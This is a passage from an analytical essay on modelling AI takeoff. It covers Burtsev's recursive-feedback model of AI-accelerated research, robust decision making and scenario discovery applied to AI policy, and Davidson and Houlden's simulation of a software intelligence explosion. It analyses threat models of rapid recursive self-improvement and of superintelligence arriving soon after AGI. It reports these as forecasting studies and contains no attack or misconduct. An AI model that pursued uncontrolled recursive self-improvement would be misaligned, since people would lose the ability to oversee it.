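The transmitted fraction does not measure how autonomous the AI is. It can be high even when many people are involved, if they check and use the AI's work efficiently, and a fully automated laboratory can have a low one if its output keeps failing tests.

Burtsev combines these in one equation:

dx/dt = r f(x) e^Φ

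The baseline pace of research is r, f falls as research gets harder, and e^Φ is the multiplier from AI's help. Φ adds up the transmitted gain χa over all the capability AI had reached τ years earlier.

To find out when feedback amplifies itself, Burtsev considers a small lead, ξ, over the path that AI would otherwise have followed. If v is the current pace of progress, then:

dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ)

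The term with σ shrinks the lead, because a system that is further ahead faces harder research. The term with χa enlarges it, because the lead that existed τ years ago is now helping research. At the boundary the lead stays constant, so it was the same size τ years ago and the delay makes no difference. The pace v multiplies both terms, so it cancels as well. That leaves χa = σ, and the ratio of the two sides is the recursive reproduction number from the phase maps:

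R = χa/σ

Leads grow only when R is above 1. With illustrative values of 3 for a, 0.8 for χ and 2 for σ, R is 1.2. If slow human review cut χ, the transmitted fraction, to 0.5, R would fall to 0.75 even though the AI was no worse.

### The sweep and the four scenarios

To run the model, Burtsev has to choose curves for hardness and transmission. He sets f(x) = (1 − x)^β, which gives a hardness of β/(1 − x), and χ = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)). (His β and k are not the parameters that have those names in the earlier growth equations.) With β at 2, hardness is 2 today, 4 at the AGI mark of 0.5 and 10 at the superintelligence mark of 0.8. With k at 10, the transmitted fraction is 0.5 today and 0.99 at AGI. The reproduction number is then:

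R = (a/β) × χ(x) × (1 − x)

As capability rises, χ rises and 1 − x falls, so R can peak in between. The boundary at a/β ≈ 1.42 in Burtsev's first phase map can be calculated from this peak. With k = 10, setting the slope of χ(x)(1 − x) to zero gives e^(10x) + 10x = 9, so x is about 0.195. At that point χ is about 0.876 and 1 − x is about 0.805, so their product is about 0.705. The peak of R is therefore 0.705 × a/β, which exceeds 1 when a/β exceeds 1/0.705, or about 1.42.

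By the same formula, the boundary stays between 1 and 2 for every positive k, because χ runs from 0.5 towards 1. So in these equations, there is always some self-amplification when a/β is above 2, and never any when it is below 1. These limits are more useful than the figure of 1.42 because they don't require a guess about steepness.

The four scenarios differ only in a. If all of the gain got through, moving from today's capability to the limit of the current research paradigm would multiply research productivity by e^a. That multiplier is about 1.6 when a is 0.5, 20 when a is 3, 400 when a is 6, and 3.3 million when a is 15. The crossing times in this table are Burtsev's, in years from 2026. The column on self-amplification is arithmetic from his formula:

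| Scenario | a | R is above 1 while x is | AGI | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | never | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | never | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

In both the rapid transition and the transient takeoff, AI research is already self-amplifying in 2026, meaning R is above 1. In the rapid transition, R is still above 1 when AI passes both marks, but in the transient takeoff, it falls below 1 between them.

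Feedback affects the superintelligence date much more than the AGI date. Between the weakest and strongest feedback, the AGI date moves by about 17 years and the superintelligence date by about 69. People who roughly agree about when AGI will arrive could therefore disagree by decades about when superintelligence will follow.

### Delay, networks and hardware

The delay doesn't affect whether a lead grows, but it limits how fast. Burtsev shows that as research effort increases without limit, the growth rate of a lead approaches (ln R)/τ, meaning the lead multiplies by R once per delay. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, a lead can double at most once every six months. Extra researchers can't make it grow faster than that unless they raise R or shorten the time it takes to build and release a new system.

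At low effort, growth is far slower than the limit. By arithmetic from Burtsev's equation, R starts at 1.5 in the transient takeoff, but a small lead initially grows by only about 4% a year, which an observer would struggle to distinguish from ordinary progress. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification, so the slope of a benchmark chart can't show whether it is happening.

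He then allows several laboratories to learn from one another. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two laboratories turns a lead of 1 into 0.7 for itself and 0.5 for its rival in each round of development. Neither would be self-amplifying alone. But if one of them starts with a lead of 1, the total after a round is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, and after another it is 1.44. The general measure is the spectral radius of the table of transfers, which is the factor by which leads across the whole network eventually grow per round. It can be above 1 when every laboratory's own figure is below 1. Burtsev proves this for a network without delays and then simulates three networks with delays. The effort column compares research effort with the level in the four main scenarios, and all times are in years:

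| Network | Effort | Delay | AGI | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.40 | 16.53 | 6.13 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 12.58 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 8.97 | 13.42 | 4.45 |

The open ecosystem has the shortest gap despite the lowest effort, because its laboratories share improvements freely. This ranking is much weaker evidence than the algebra. The three networks differ in effort, delay and transfers at once, and Burtsev chose every value for illustration, so other choices could reorder them. The table doesn't support a general claim that openness shortens the gap more than secrecy does.

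The main scenarios also assume that data centres and power supplies grow as fast as the software needs. To relax this assumption, Burtsev supposes that superintelligence takes 100 times as much computing power as AGI and that the supply grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. He then varies the initial supply in the weak scenario. If the supply is eight times what AGI needs when the AGI software is ready, hardware causes no delay. If it is twice what AGI needs, hardware delays superintelligence by about four years on these numbers. If it is only three quarters of what AGI needs, hardware delays AGI too.

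The same arithmetic changes the rapid transition far more. Even with eight times the computing power that AGI needs, the supply would take about ten years to reach the level needed for superintelligence. The gap of less than half a year between AGI and superintelligence would then apply only to the software, and a working superintelligence would not arrive until about a decade after AGI. In the terms of Kuorikoski and colleagues, unlimited hardware is a Galilean assumption, and removing it shows that hardware could matter a great deal. Removing the assumption doesn't change R in this version of the model, although Burtsev notes that more computing power could also raise the recursive gain or shorten the delay.

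### Sorting the results

The 72-year gap between AGI and superintelligence without feedback is a parameter artefact. The earlier rule that the time to reach level x is proportional to x/(1 − x) holds only when β is 2. When β is 1, the time is proportional to ln(1/(1 − x)). The table below uses this arithmetic, plus the matching formula for β = 3, and resets the baseline pace each time so that AGI still takes 24 years:

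| β | Superintelligence mark | Years to superintelligence | Gap after AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 96 | 72 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 56 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 192 | 168 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 56 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 216 | 192 |

There is no data to support choosing one of these rows over another. The AGI date that sets the pace, taken from a survey, is also uncertain. With Burtsev's other choices unchanged, the baseline gap is always three times the wait for AGI. The middle half of the 205 experts' answers ran from 2039 to 2065, which gives gaps from 39 to 117 years.

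One part of the compression result holds for any choice of β or of the two marks, provided that AI's contribution keeps accumulating as Burtsev's equation assumes. AI's help with research never decreases in that equation, so it speeds up the stretch after AGI by at least as large a factor as the stretch before. With a = 3, for instance, AGI takes 54% as long to arrive as it would without feedback, and the stretch after AGI takes 16% as long.

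The model's functional form makes the threshold independent of research effort, whatever the parameter values. Likewise, the threshold in dA/dt = kA^p does not depend on k, and the elasticity threshold of Cunningham and colleagues is also at 1. This agreement does not establish a robust theorem, because at least the first two models share the assumption that effort multiplies everything. Levins's two population models similarly shared a feature that nobody had intended.

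A small change to the equation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose some human research continues without AI's help and adds to the AI-assisted work. The reproduction number then becomes sχa/σ, where s is the AI-assisted share of progress. If χa/σ is 1.5 and s is 0.8, the result is 1.2, and leads grow. Tripling the unassisted human work speeds up progress but cuts s to 0.57, which lowers the reproduction number to 0.86, so the extra effort ends self-amplification. Burtsev limits his claim to the "minimal model" and recognises that the transmitted fraction may depend on the scale of research, for example if human reviewers can't keep up.

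The finding that amplification always ends also comes from the model's form. It holds for any positive β and any finite gain, because Burtsev assumes a fixed limit to what the current research paradigm can achieve, and hardness rises towards infinity near that limit. The equation dA/dt = kA^p has no such limit, so growth with p above 1 keeps accelerating. Burtsev doesn't claim the limit is permanent. If a breakthrough moved it from 1 to 1.5 when capability was 0.5, R in the weak scenario would jump from about 0.74 to 1.49, and a new period of amplification would begin.

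The curve chosen for the transmitted fraction affects which scenarios become self-amplifying. Its formula fixes today's fraction at one half whatever the steepness k, so sweeping k never tests that value. If the curve kept the same shape and steepness but reached one half at the AGI mark instead, then by the same arithmetic as before, the peak of R would exceed 1 only when a/β is above about 3.4. The weak supercriticality and transient takeoff scenarios, with a/β ratios of 1.5 and 3, would never become self-amplifying, and only the rapid transition would.

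## The view that sweeps should find policies that hold up across many futures

The scenarios in Burtsev's model differ by decades in how soon superintelligence would follow AGI, and no data yet favours one of them over the others. Analysts of deep uncertainty think a government can still use such a model to make a decision. They propose a policy, simulate it in all of those futures and thousands more, and look for the conditions in which it fails. Then they revise the policy and test it again. If they find a version that performs acceptably in nearly every future, people can adopt it without first agreeing on which future is coming.

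### From insight to decisions

The approach grew out of an argument in the early 1980s at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Lempert recounts in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that RAND had invested heavily in computer simulations of combat when Argentina landed troops on the Falkland Islands in April 1982. The British task force needed about two months to get there, and everyone knew which forces each side had. Colleagues who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying the simulations were for insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the models' predictions.

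Anyone who uses an unfitted AI model only to compare mechanisms faces the same challenge. Lempert thinks the sceptics should have asked instead whether the simulations could help the British decide which forces to send and how to use them. Even a perfect probability distribution over the war's outcomes would not have settled that, and he thinks the British could have decided well without one.

Steven Bankes of RAND developed the argument into a distinction between consolidative and exploratory models in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). A large set of exploratory runs can suggest hypotheses, and a single run can refute a claim such as "this policy always works". The set can also show whether a policy is robust, meaning that it performs well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. In 2003 Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes built a full procedure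 for finding robust policies, which they called robust decision making. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

Most analysts first try to agree on how likely each future is and then rank the options. *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert, 2021) calls this "predict then act". Robust decision making reverses the order and starts with the options. One reason is that opponents of a policy can attack the forecast behind it and never discuss the policy itself. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) adds that reliance on predictions can undermine trust. Kwakkel goes further and calls the predictive use of models "highly misleading" under deep uncertainty. In AI policy, people who disagree about whether the growth exponent p is below or above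 1 may never agree on a forecast, but they might still accept the same policy if it costs little in a slow future and works in a fast one.

### Regret

Analysts often compare policies across futures by their regret, which is the difference between the best result any available policy could achieve in a given future and the result the chosen policy achieves there. In the table below, a government can pay now to prepare for very fast AI progress, or wait. The scores out of 100 are illustrative, and the regret is in brackets.

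| Policy | Slow progress | Steady progress | Explosive progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 20 (40) | 50 (30) | 90 (0) |
| Wait | 60 (0) | 80 (0) | 30 (60) |

Lempert lists several rules for choosing a policy when nobody knows the probabilities. Applied to this table, they disagree:

| Rule | What it looks for | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | the best worst case | Wait (30 against 20) |
| Savage, or minimax regret | the smallest maximum regret | Prepare now (40 against 60) |
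| Laplace | the highest average, with all futures weighted equally | Wait (56.7 against 53.3) |
| Domain | the best score in the most futures | Wait (two of three) |
| Domain with a regret limit of 45 | regret below 45 in the most futures | Prepare now (three against two) |

Lempert accepts that no rule is best in all circumstances, and decision-makers often choose the rule when they frame the problem. Analysts who use his procedure commonly pick some form of the domain rule. The version with a regret limit still compares each policy with the alternatives, but it gives less weight to the worst cases than Savage's rule does.

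Regret also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose somebody adds a third policy that scores 90 if progress is slow, 10 if it is steady and 0 if it is explosive. Its maximum regret is 90, so nobody following Savage's rule would choose it. But it raises the best available score in the slow future to 90, which raises the regret of preparing now from 40 to 70. The maximum regret of waiting is still 60, so someone following the rule would now wait, although the scores of the two original policies haven't changed. An analyst therefore has to defend the list of policies as well as the list of futures.

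The futures can include rival models as well as different parameter values. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this with climate-economy models, because experts don't strongly agree on how likely each version of a component is to be right. The study averages over the uncertain parameters within each model structure, then picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the structures. Allowing for the disagreement led to a policy that cuts emissions faster.

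### A worked case: carbon taxes and subsidies

Lempert illustrates the whole procedure with a study he and Robalino published in 2000. They wanted to know whether a government that taxes carbon should also subsidise low-carbon technology. The answer depends on factors that standard economic models represent poorly, such as how quickly firms learn from one another about new technology.

Their model had 30 uncertain parameters. They took a range for each from the economics literature and required every run to reproduce data on economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000. A vast number of combinations passed, so they searched for the most varied ones and kept 1,611 futures. Although all of these futures matched the same history, their emissions for the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten.

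Robalino and Lempert ran four policies in each future: no action, taxes only, subsidies only, and both together. The policies adapted to events. In a recession the tax fell back to its original level, and the subsidy ended once the technology reached a set market share or failed to reach a minimum share within some number of years. Taxes only and the combined policy consistently beat the other two. Robalino and Lempert then charted the regret of these two policies for every pair of the five parameters most strongly correlated with emissions. The combined policy had lower and less variable regret except where new technology spread easily, climate change did little damage, or both. Even there its regret was fairly small, while the regret of taxes alone was fairly large everywhere else.

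This comparison covered only a few of the 30 parameters, so the analysts ran a search algorithm over the others to look for a future that would contradict their conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible counterexample. A search like this is better evidence than a high count of successful runs because it looks for failures, but it can find only those the model can produce.

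### Scenario discovery

The carbon study came before scenario discovery, the method analysts now use to find where a policy fails. They label each run as a success or a failure, then use an algorithm to look for simple conditions on the parameters that pick out the failures. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) calls these failures vulnerable cases, meaning combinations of inputs for which a policy misses its performance requirements.

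The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. It starts with a box that contains every run and whose sides are the ranges of the parameters. It tries cutting a thin slice, such as 5% of the runs, from either end of each range, and makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the runs still in the box. Repeating this produces a series of smaller boxes, and the analyst picks one. The method is "patient" because each slice is thin, so one bad cut does little harm.

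In 2010, Bryant and Lempert proposed measures of a box's quality, which Lempert summarises in his 2021 slides. Coverage is the share of all failures that are inside the box. Density is the share of runs inside the box that are failures. If a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and a box of 180 runs contains 150 of those failures, the box's coverage is 150/200, or 75%, and its density is 150/180, or 83%. The analyst also wants a box with few enough conditions for people to understand.

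Raising density usually lowers coverage, as the equation dA/dt = kA^p shows. Suppose a safety programme takes ten years to complete and fails if the singularity comes sooner, which happens when k(p − 1) is above 0.1. With k spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.1 and p from 0.5 to 2, the programme fails in about 51% of the space. Here are two boxes that describe the failures:

| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
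| p above 1.2 | 95% | 90% |
| p above 1.2 and k above 0.3 | 83% | 98% |

The extra condition removes most of the successes from the box, but also an eighth of the failures. No box can separate the two exactly, because the boundary between them is a curve.

Lempert describes a use of scenario discovery in Sacramento, where the regional council wanted its 2016 transport plan to improve mobility and equity and to meet strict limits on greenhouse gases by 2035. The analysis showed that success depended mainly on vehicles' fuel efficiency and on how strongly driving responds to its cost and to economic growth, so planners can monitor those factors.

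PRIM can give poor results when a model has many inputs and each run takes a lot of computation. Arzamasov (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, trained a statistical model on the available runs and used it to label many more points for PRIM. On average, this cut the required simulation runs by 75%.

### Applications to AI policy

Supporters of these methods on the forum LessWrong argue that nobody has credible probabilities for questions such as when AGI will arrive, so policymakers should limit regret across plausible futures instead of maximising expected benefit. *Rebooting AI Governance* outlines how a modeller might look for such policies, starting with a simulation of governments, companies, civil society groups and users as separate agents that follow their own rules. An algorithm would then search for policy packages that couldn't do better on one goal without doing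 worse on another, and the modeller would test those packages in tens of thousands of futures.

The article sketches two examples, fairness in AI systems and existential risk, which it describes as very rough and preliminary. It doesn't test any policy. It also warns against adding an AI takeoff to a standard climate and economy model, because the result would inherit assumptions such as perfect foresight. This is a useful warning about artefacts of a model's form.

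In 2025, RAND published a study that used computational exploratory modelling in AI governance. Sytsma's *Managing AI's Economic Future* applied robust decision making to the question of how governments can support growth from AI without a large rise in inequality. The model separates horizontal automation, in which machines take over tasks from people, from vertical automation, which improves tasks that machines already do. Sytsma tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for the two kinds across thousands of futures, which varied in the pace of automation, the size of productivity gains, how far production tasks depend on one another, and other uncertain parameters. He scored each package on growth in income and inequality, on regret, and on how often it met its targets. A year later, a writer proposing a consultancy to build such models for think tanks still knew of nobody doing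 this kind of work in AI governance.

All the best packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. Whether governments should also encourage horizontal automation or hold it back depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads without help. Sytsma also found that many packages could deliver moderate growth, while transformative growth required increasingly specific technology and policy. For a government that wants to at least maintain historical growth while managing inequality, he suggests strong incentives for vertical automation and moderate limits on horizontal automation.

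The study does apply the method, and a forecast based on one set of parameters couldn't have established its result. But the result depends on dividing automation into two kinds, and Sytsma says researchers still need better ways to tell them apart in firms and industries. A government might struggle to subsidise one without subsidising the other. The study is about growth and inequality, so it offers little guidance on recursive self-improvement or loss of control over AI.

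A second RAND study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), uses similar tools but doesn't search for a robust policy. It compares a world that restricts AI to assistive tools with one that allows autonomous agents able to replicate themselves. In a Monte Carlo simulation from 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6) and ended up about 3.6 times as large as the one without them. A constant lead of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large after twenty years, so the larger figure probably reflects a minority of runs with very high growth. In a regression tree, which splits runs into groups by their parameter values, the two most important inputs were the rate at which computing power converts into AI agents and the rate of investment in computing power.

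Sytsma also assumes that people have solved AI's safety and alignment problems in the world with agents. This leaves out the futures in which a government would gain most from restricting agents. Sytsma partly allows for this by calculating how large the unmodelled benefits of restriction, such as safety, would have to be to justify it. On average, they would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on attitudes to risk. A robust decision analysis would include futures in which alignment fails in the sweep.

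Other organisations look for robust AI policies through discussion. *AI Preparedness* (Janků, Bogerd and colleagues) recommends twenty policy options for Europe after checking each against five AI futures. Its publisher, the Centre for Future Generations, first identified 25 parameters that could shape the course of AI, and five futures can cover very few combinations of them. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that 46 leaders from AI companies, trade unions and other groups met in July 2026 to look for actions worth taking in either of two futures. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants respond to an AGI crisis.

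In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should try to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keep its long-term options open. The economists Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examine how several AI scenarios would affect the federal debt, and conclude that policies robust to different scenarios would be especially valuable. People discussing policies can consider political and military matters that nobody knows how to put into equations, but they can't check thousands of combinations of conditions, so they may miss a failure that needs three or four unusual ones at once.

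### Objections and replies

Sytsma defines robustness as the "probability of achieving desired outcomes across scenarios". But the share of runs in which a policy succeeds depends on the chosen ranges, so, like the share of runs that explode, it isn't a probability. The share also changes when analysts divide the futures differently. In the earlier table, waiting wins in two of three futures. If the analyst splits explosive progress into three versions with the same scores, preparing now wins in three of five, even though there is no new evidence about AI.

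Defenders reply that the useful result of a sweep is the boundary between success and failure, and that readers can apply probabilities afterward. In the carbon study, Robalino and Lempert charted which policy was better for each probability of serious climate damage and of obstacles to new technology, so readers could look up the better policy given their own beliefs. In the table, preparing now has the higher expected score if the probability of explosive progress is above about 37%, assuming slow and steady progress are equally likely. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above that figure.

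The choice of ranges is harder to defend. Leaving a future out has the same effect on the decision as giving it a probability of zero. Without the explosive future, waiting is better in every column of the table, so the case for preparing depends on someone deciding that explosive progress is plausible. Wide ranges don't fully solve this, because under Savage's rule a single far-fetched future can determine the choice.

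Lempert recommends including futures that match the beliefs of each group involved. His 2021 slides describe an imaginary lakeside town whose residents hold three worldviews. The analyst finds the best policies under each worldview, measures how much regret they cause under the others, and looks for a compromise. This stops one group from excluding the futures that another group fears, but it doesn't guarantee an acceptable compromise exists.

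Choosing a robust policy can also mean giving up better results in some futures. In the table, preparing now loses 40 points if progress is slow and 30 if it is steady. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate and economy models, warns that choosing the policy with the best worst case is often too conservative, and that no method for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique answer.

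The usual reply is to make the policy adaptive. Planners start with inexpensive steps, choose signposts to monitor, and decide in advance what to do if one shows that an assumption is failing. Lempert reports that four neighbouring cities in North Carolina now plan their water supply this way, with triggers based on the changing risk of a shortage.

Signposts may be less helpful for explosive AI progress. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes a year, and a government acts only if the second is shorter. If p is 1.5, the second doubling takes 0.71 years, which is a clear signal, but only 1.7 years then remain before the singularity. If p is 1.1, about 13 years remain, but the second doubling is only 7% shorter than the first, and measurement error could easily hide that. The signal is clearest when there is least time to act, so preparation that takes several years has to begin before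 the signal is clear.

Evidence that the method improves decisions is also limited. Lempert cites some laboratory and field evaluations but calls for many more. Building a suitable model costs more than many organisations can afford. Researchers also don't yet know when two groups that frame the same problem differently would end up with the same policy.

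## The view that guessed parameters should carry probabilities

An analyst searching for robust policies must still decide which futures are plausible enough to include. Many AI forecasters conclude that probabilities are unavoidable and that modellers should state them. These forecasters run Monte Carlo forecasts and publish the share of runs with a given outcome as their probability of that outcome.

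### The case for stating odds

Many decisions depend on how likely something is. In the earlier example of a government that could prepare for explosive AI progress or wait, preparing had the higher expected score once the probability of explosive progress passed about 37%. A sweep can find that threshold, but the government also has to judge whether the real probability is above it.

People make such judgements whether or not they write them down. The AI Futures Project presents its model as a way to do openly what its members would otherwise do in their heads. It also has doubts about the expert opinion that a government might use instead. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could do every human job. Those two events should happen at about the same time, so the respondents' answers depended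 heavily on the wording of the question.

Explicit probabilities are also easier to criticise than a statement like "progress might be very fast". A reader who thinks a range is too narrow can widen it, run the model again and see what changes.

These probabilities still depend on the model having the right form. Epoch AI calls its GATE model's predictions "conditional forecasts", and the term also fits Monte Carlo forecasts.

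Tom Davidson produced an early model of this kind in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He measured the gap in effective compute, which combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a public website where visitors can change the model's parameters. The site includes a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 draws and another with a more aggressive distribution for the computation needed to automate every task, so readers can see how much that one guess matters.

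### Davidson and Houlden's model

Davidson returned to the subject with Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Their simulation begins when AI can do all the work of AI researchers. They define this as replacing each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much cognitive labour. They ask how much progress would come from better software alone, meaning algorithms, data and ways of using trained models. They hold computing power fixed, which they call conservative because it would probably keep growing.

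The equations extend the Jones growth model from earlier. Without the constants that set the units, they are:

dS/dt = R^λ S^(1−β)

R = L^α C^(1−α)

S is the level of software, R is research input, L is the labour of AI researchers and C is the computing power available for experiments. The exponent α sets the weight of labour relative to computing power. As before, λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. Better software means more AI labour, so L rises in proportion to S while C stays constant. Substituting S for L gives the familiar equation dS/dt = kS^p, with p = 1 + λα − β.

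Returns to research are r = λα/β. The parameter q = λα is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel labour doubles. (The paper writes q as p, which has a different meaning here.) Whether progress speeds up depends only on r, but how sharply it speeds up also depends on q, because p = 1 + q(1 − 1/r). At the paper's median values of 1.2 for r and 0.3 for q, p is 1.05, so each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the last.

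If r were fixed above 1, software would become infinite in a finite time. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by adding an effective limit, a level beyond which software can't improve. Each doubling of software lowers r by the same amount, and r reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, and progress slows from then on. They say this rule could easily be wrong, since returns might fall much earlier or stay high until software is close to the limit.

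The simulation needs four inputs:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to limits, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour, q | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The first three parameters largely determine the results. Davidson and Houlden get the fourth by multiplying a λ of 0.6 by an α of 0.5, and they say they know of no good evidence about λ.

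### How they chose the ranges

The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves just after full automation than it did in 2020–2024. Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates. Five AI researchers, asked directly about the total speed-up, gave answers implying about 10 times faster software progress. When the same survey asked about separate sources of speed-up, the answers implied 28 times. Interviews about how much researchers would slow down with less computing power implied 21, and the growth model gives 15. A fifth method gave 5 for AI somewhat like Davidson and Houlden's and 417 for a much more capable system.

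The median they chose, 8, is lower than all of these except the 5. They wanted to be conservative because weaker AI systems will have found some of the easy improvements before full automation arrives. That is a reasonable argument for a lower median, but it doesn't show that the median should be 8 in particular.

There is more data on returns to research. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research input, then make five adjustments. The last column of this table gives the calculated chance that r is above 1 if the analyst stops at that row and uses a log-uniform range from a third of the median to three times the median, as Davidson and Houlden do for their final estimate.

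| Step | Median r | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 | 65% |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | 97% |
| Further improvements after training | 4 | 100% |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 | 100% |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 | 74% |
| Returns fall before full automation | 1.2 | 58% |

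The final 58% therefore depends on five corrections, several of them rough guesses; some raise the figure and others lower it. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argues that research in this area has so far used flawed data and models, and that the lack of strong evidence is the main reason experts disagree.

The distance to limits is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researchers takes 10^28 arithmetic operations, compared with about 10^24 that a human brain performs in 30 years of learning. That leaves room for a 10,000-fold gain, or four orders of magnitude, before AI learns as efficiently as people. They widen this estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

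They then list ways to improve on human learning:

| Source of improvement | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data than a person sees in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
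| Better coordination between researchers | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low guesses gives about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and might count some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this range as 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

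### What the simulation found

Davidson and Houlden drew the distance to limits from a uniform distribution, which gives equal chances to intervals of equal length. They drew the other three parameters from log-uniform distributions, which give equal chances to equal ratios. An initial speed-up between 2 and 4, for example, is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The results were:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
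|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

They round the one-year figures to about 60% and 20%, and say that at most one significant figure should be taken seriously. A "year" of progress here includes recent gains from more computing power. They assume that software has supplied half of recent progress and has been doubling every three months, so software alone has to double 24 times to match three years of overall progress.

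Running the published equations with every input at its median produces a typical explosion. Software progress jumps to eight times its recent pace, speeds up by about another third, and then slows. Three years of progress take just over seven months, and the first year contains about 4.4 years of progress. Most of this progress comes from the initial jump, and the feedback loop adds only a little.

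The outcome changes sharply with r. Keeping the other inputs at their medians gives these times:

| r at the start | Time for three years of progress |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 12 years |
| 1.0 | 11.6 months |
| 1.2 | 7.3 months |
| 2.4 | 3.2 months |

At these settings, three years of progress fit into one year whenever r starts at about 1 or higher. That is why the main result of 57% is close to the 58% chance that r is above 1. If r starts at 2.4, ten years of progress take about six months. Halving the initial speed-up doubles every time in the table.

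The paper also concludes that progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times faster than it is now without a major paradigm shift. This restates an assumption, because the simulation's range for the distance to limits stops at 16 years of progress, so no run could have produced 30 years of progress in one year.

Davidson and Houlden tested two variants. One allows for the time needed to train new AI systems, and changes the results by no more than about two percentage points. The other starts before full automation, builds up the speed-up gradually, and uses a higher median for r (1.7) and limits that are three years further away. It raises the chance of ten or more years of progress in one year to 32%, nearly double the main figure. Davidson later explained that the parameter changes outweighed the gradual build-up, which slows progress if the parameters stay the same. Davidson and Houlden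 considered the variant consistent with their broad conclusion that ten years in one is "somewhat unlikely", but reasonable changes to the guesses can alter a headline probability substantially.

### Why ignorance doesn't choose a distribution

Suppose an analyst accepts that r is between 0.4 and 3.6 but knows nothing else about it. The natural response is to treat all values equally, but this means different things on different scales. The analyst could spread the probability evenly over r itself, or evenly over its logarithm. A third option is to spread it evenly over 1/r, the number of times research input must double for software to double once. The table shows the chance of acceleration under each choice:

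| Probability spread evenly over | Median r | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 2.0 | 81% |
| the logarithm of r | 1.2 | 58% |
| 1/r | 0.72 | 33% |

All three analysts have the same range and evidence. In the example of the government deciding whether to prepare, the first two probabilities are above the 37% threshold and the third is below it, if acceleration counts as the explosive future. The government's choice would depend on whether its analyst thought about how much output a given amount of research yields or how much research a given output requires.

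The distance to limits has the same problem. Davidson and Houlden's draws are uniform in years of progress, but each year represents a tenfold gain in efficiency, so they are log-uniform in efficiency. If the draws were uniform in efficiency instead, 90% of them would fall between 15 and 16 orders of magnitude, which would be hard to defend as a neutral starting point.

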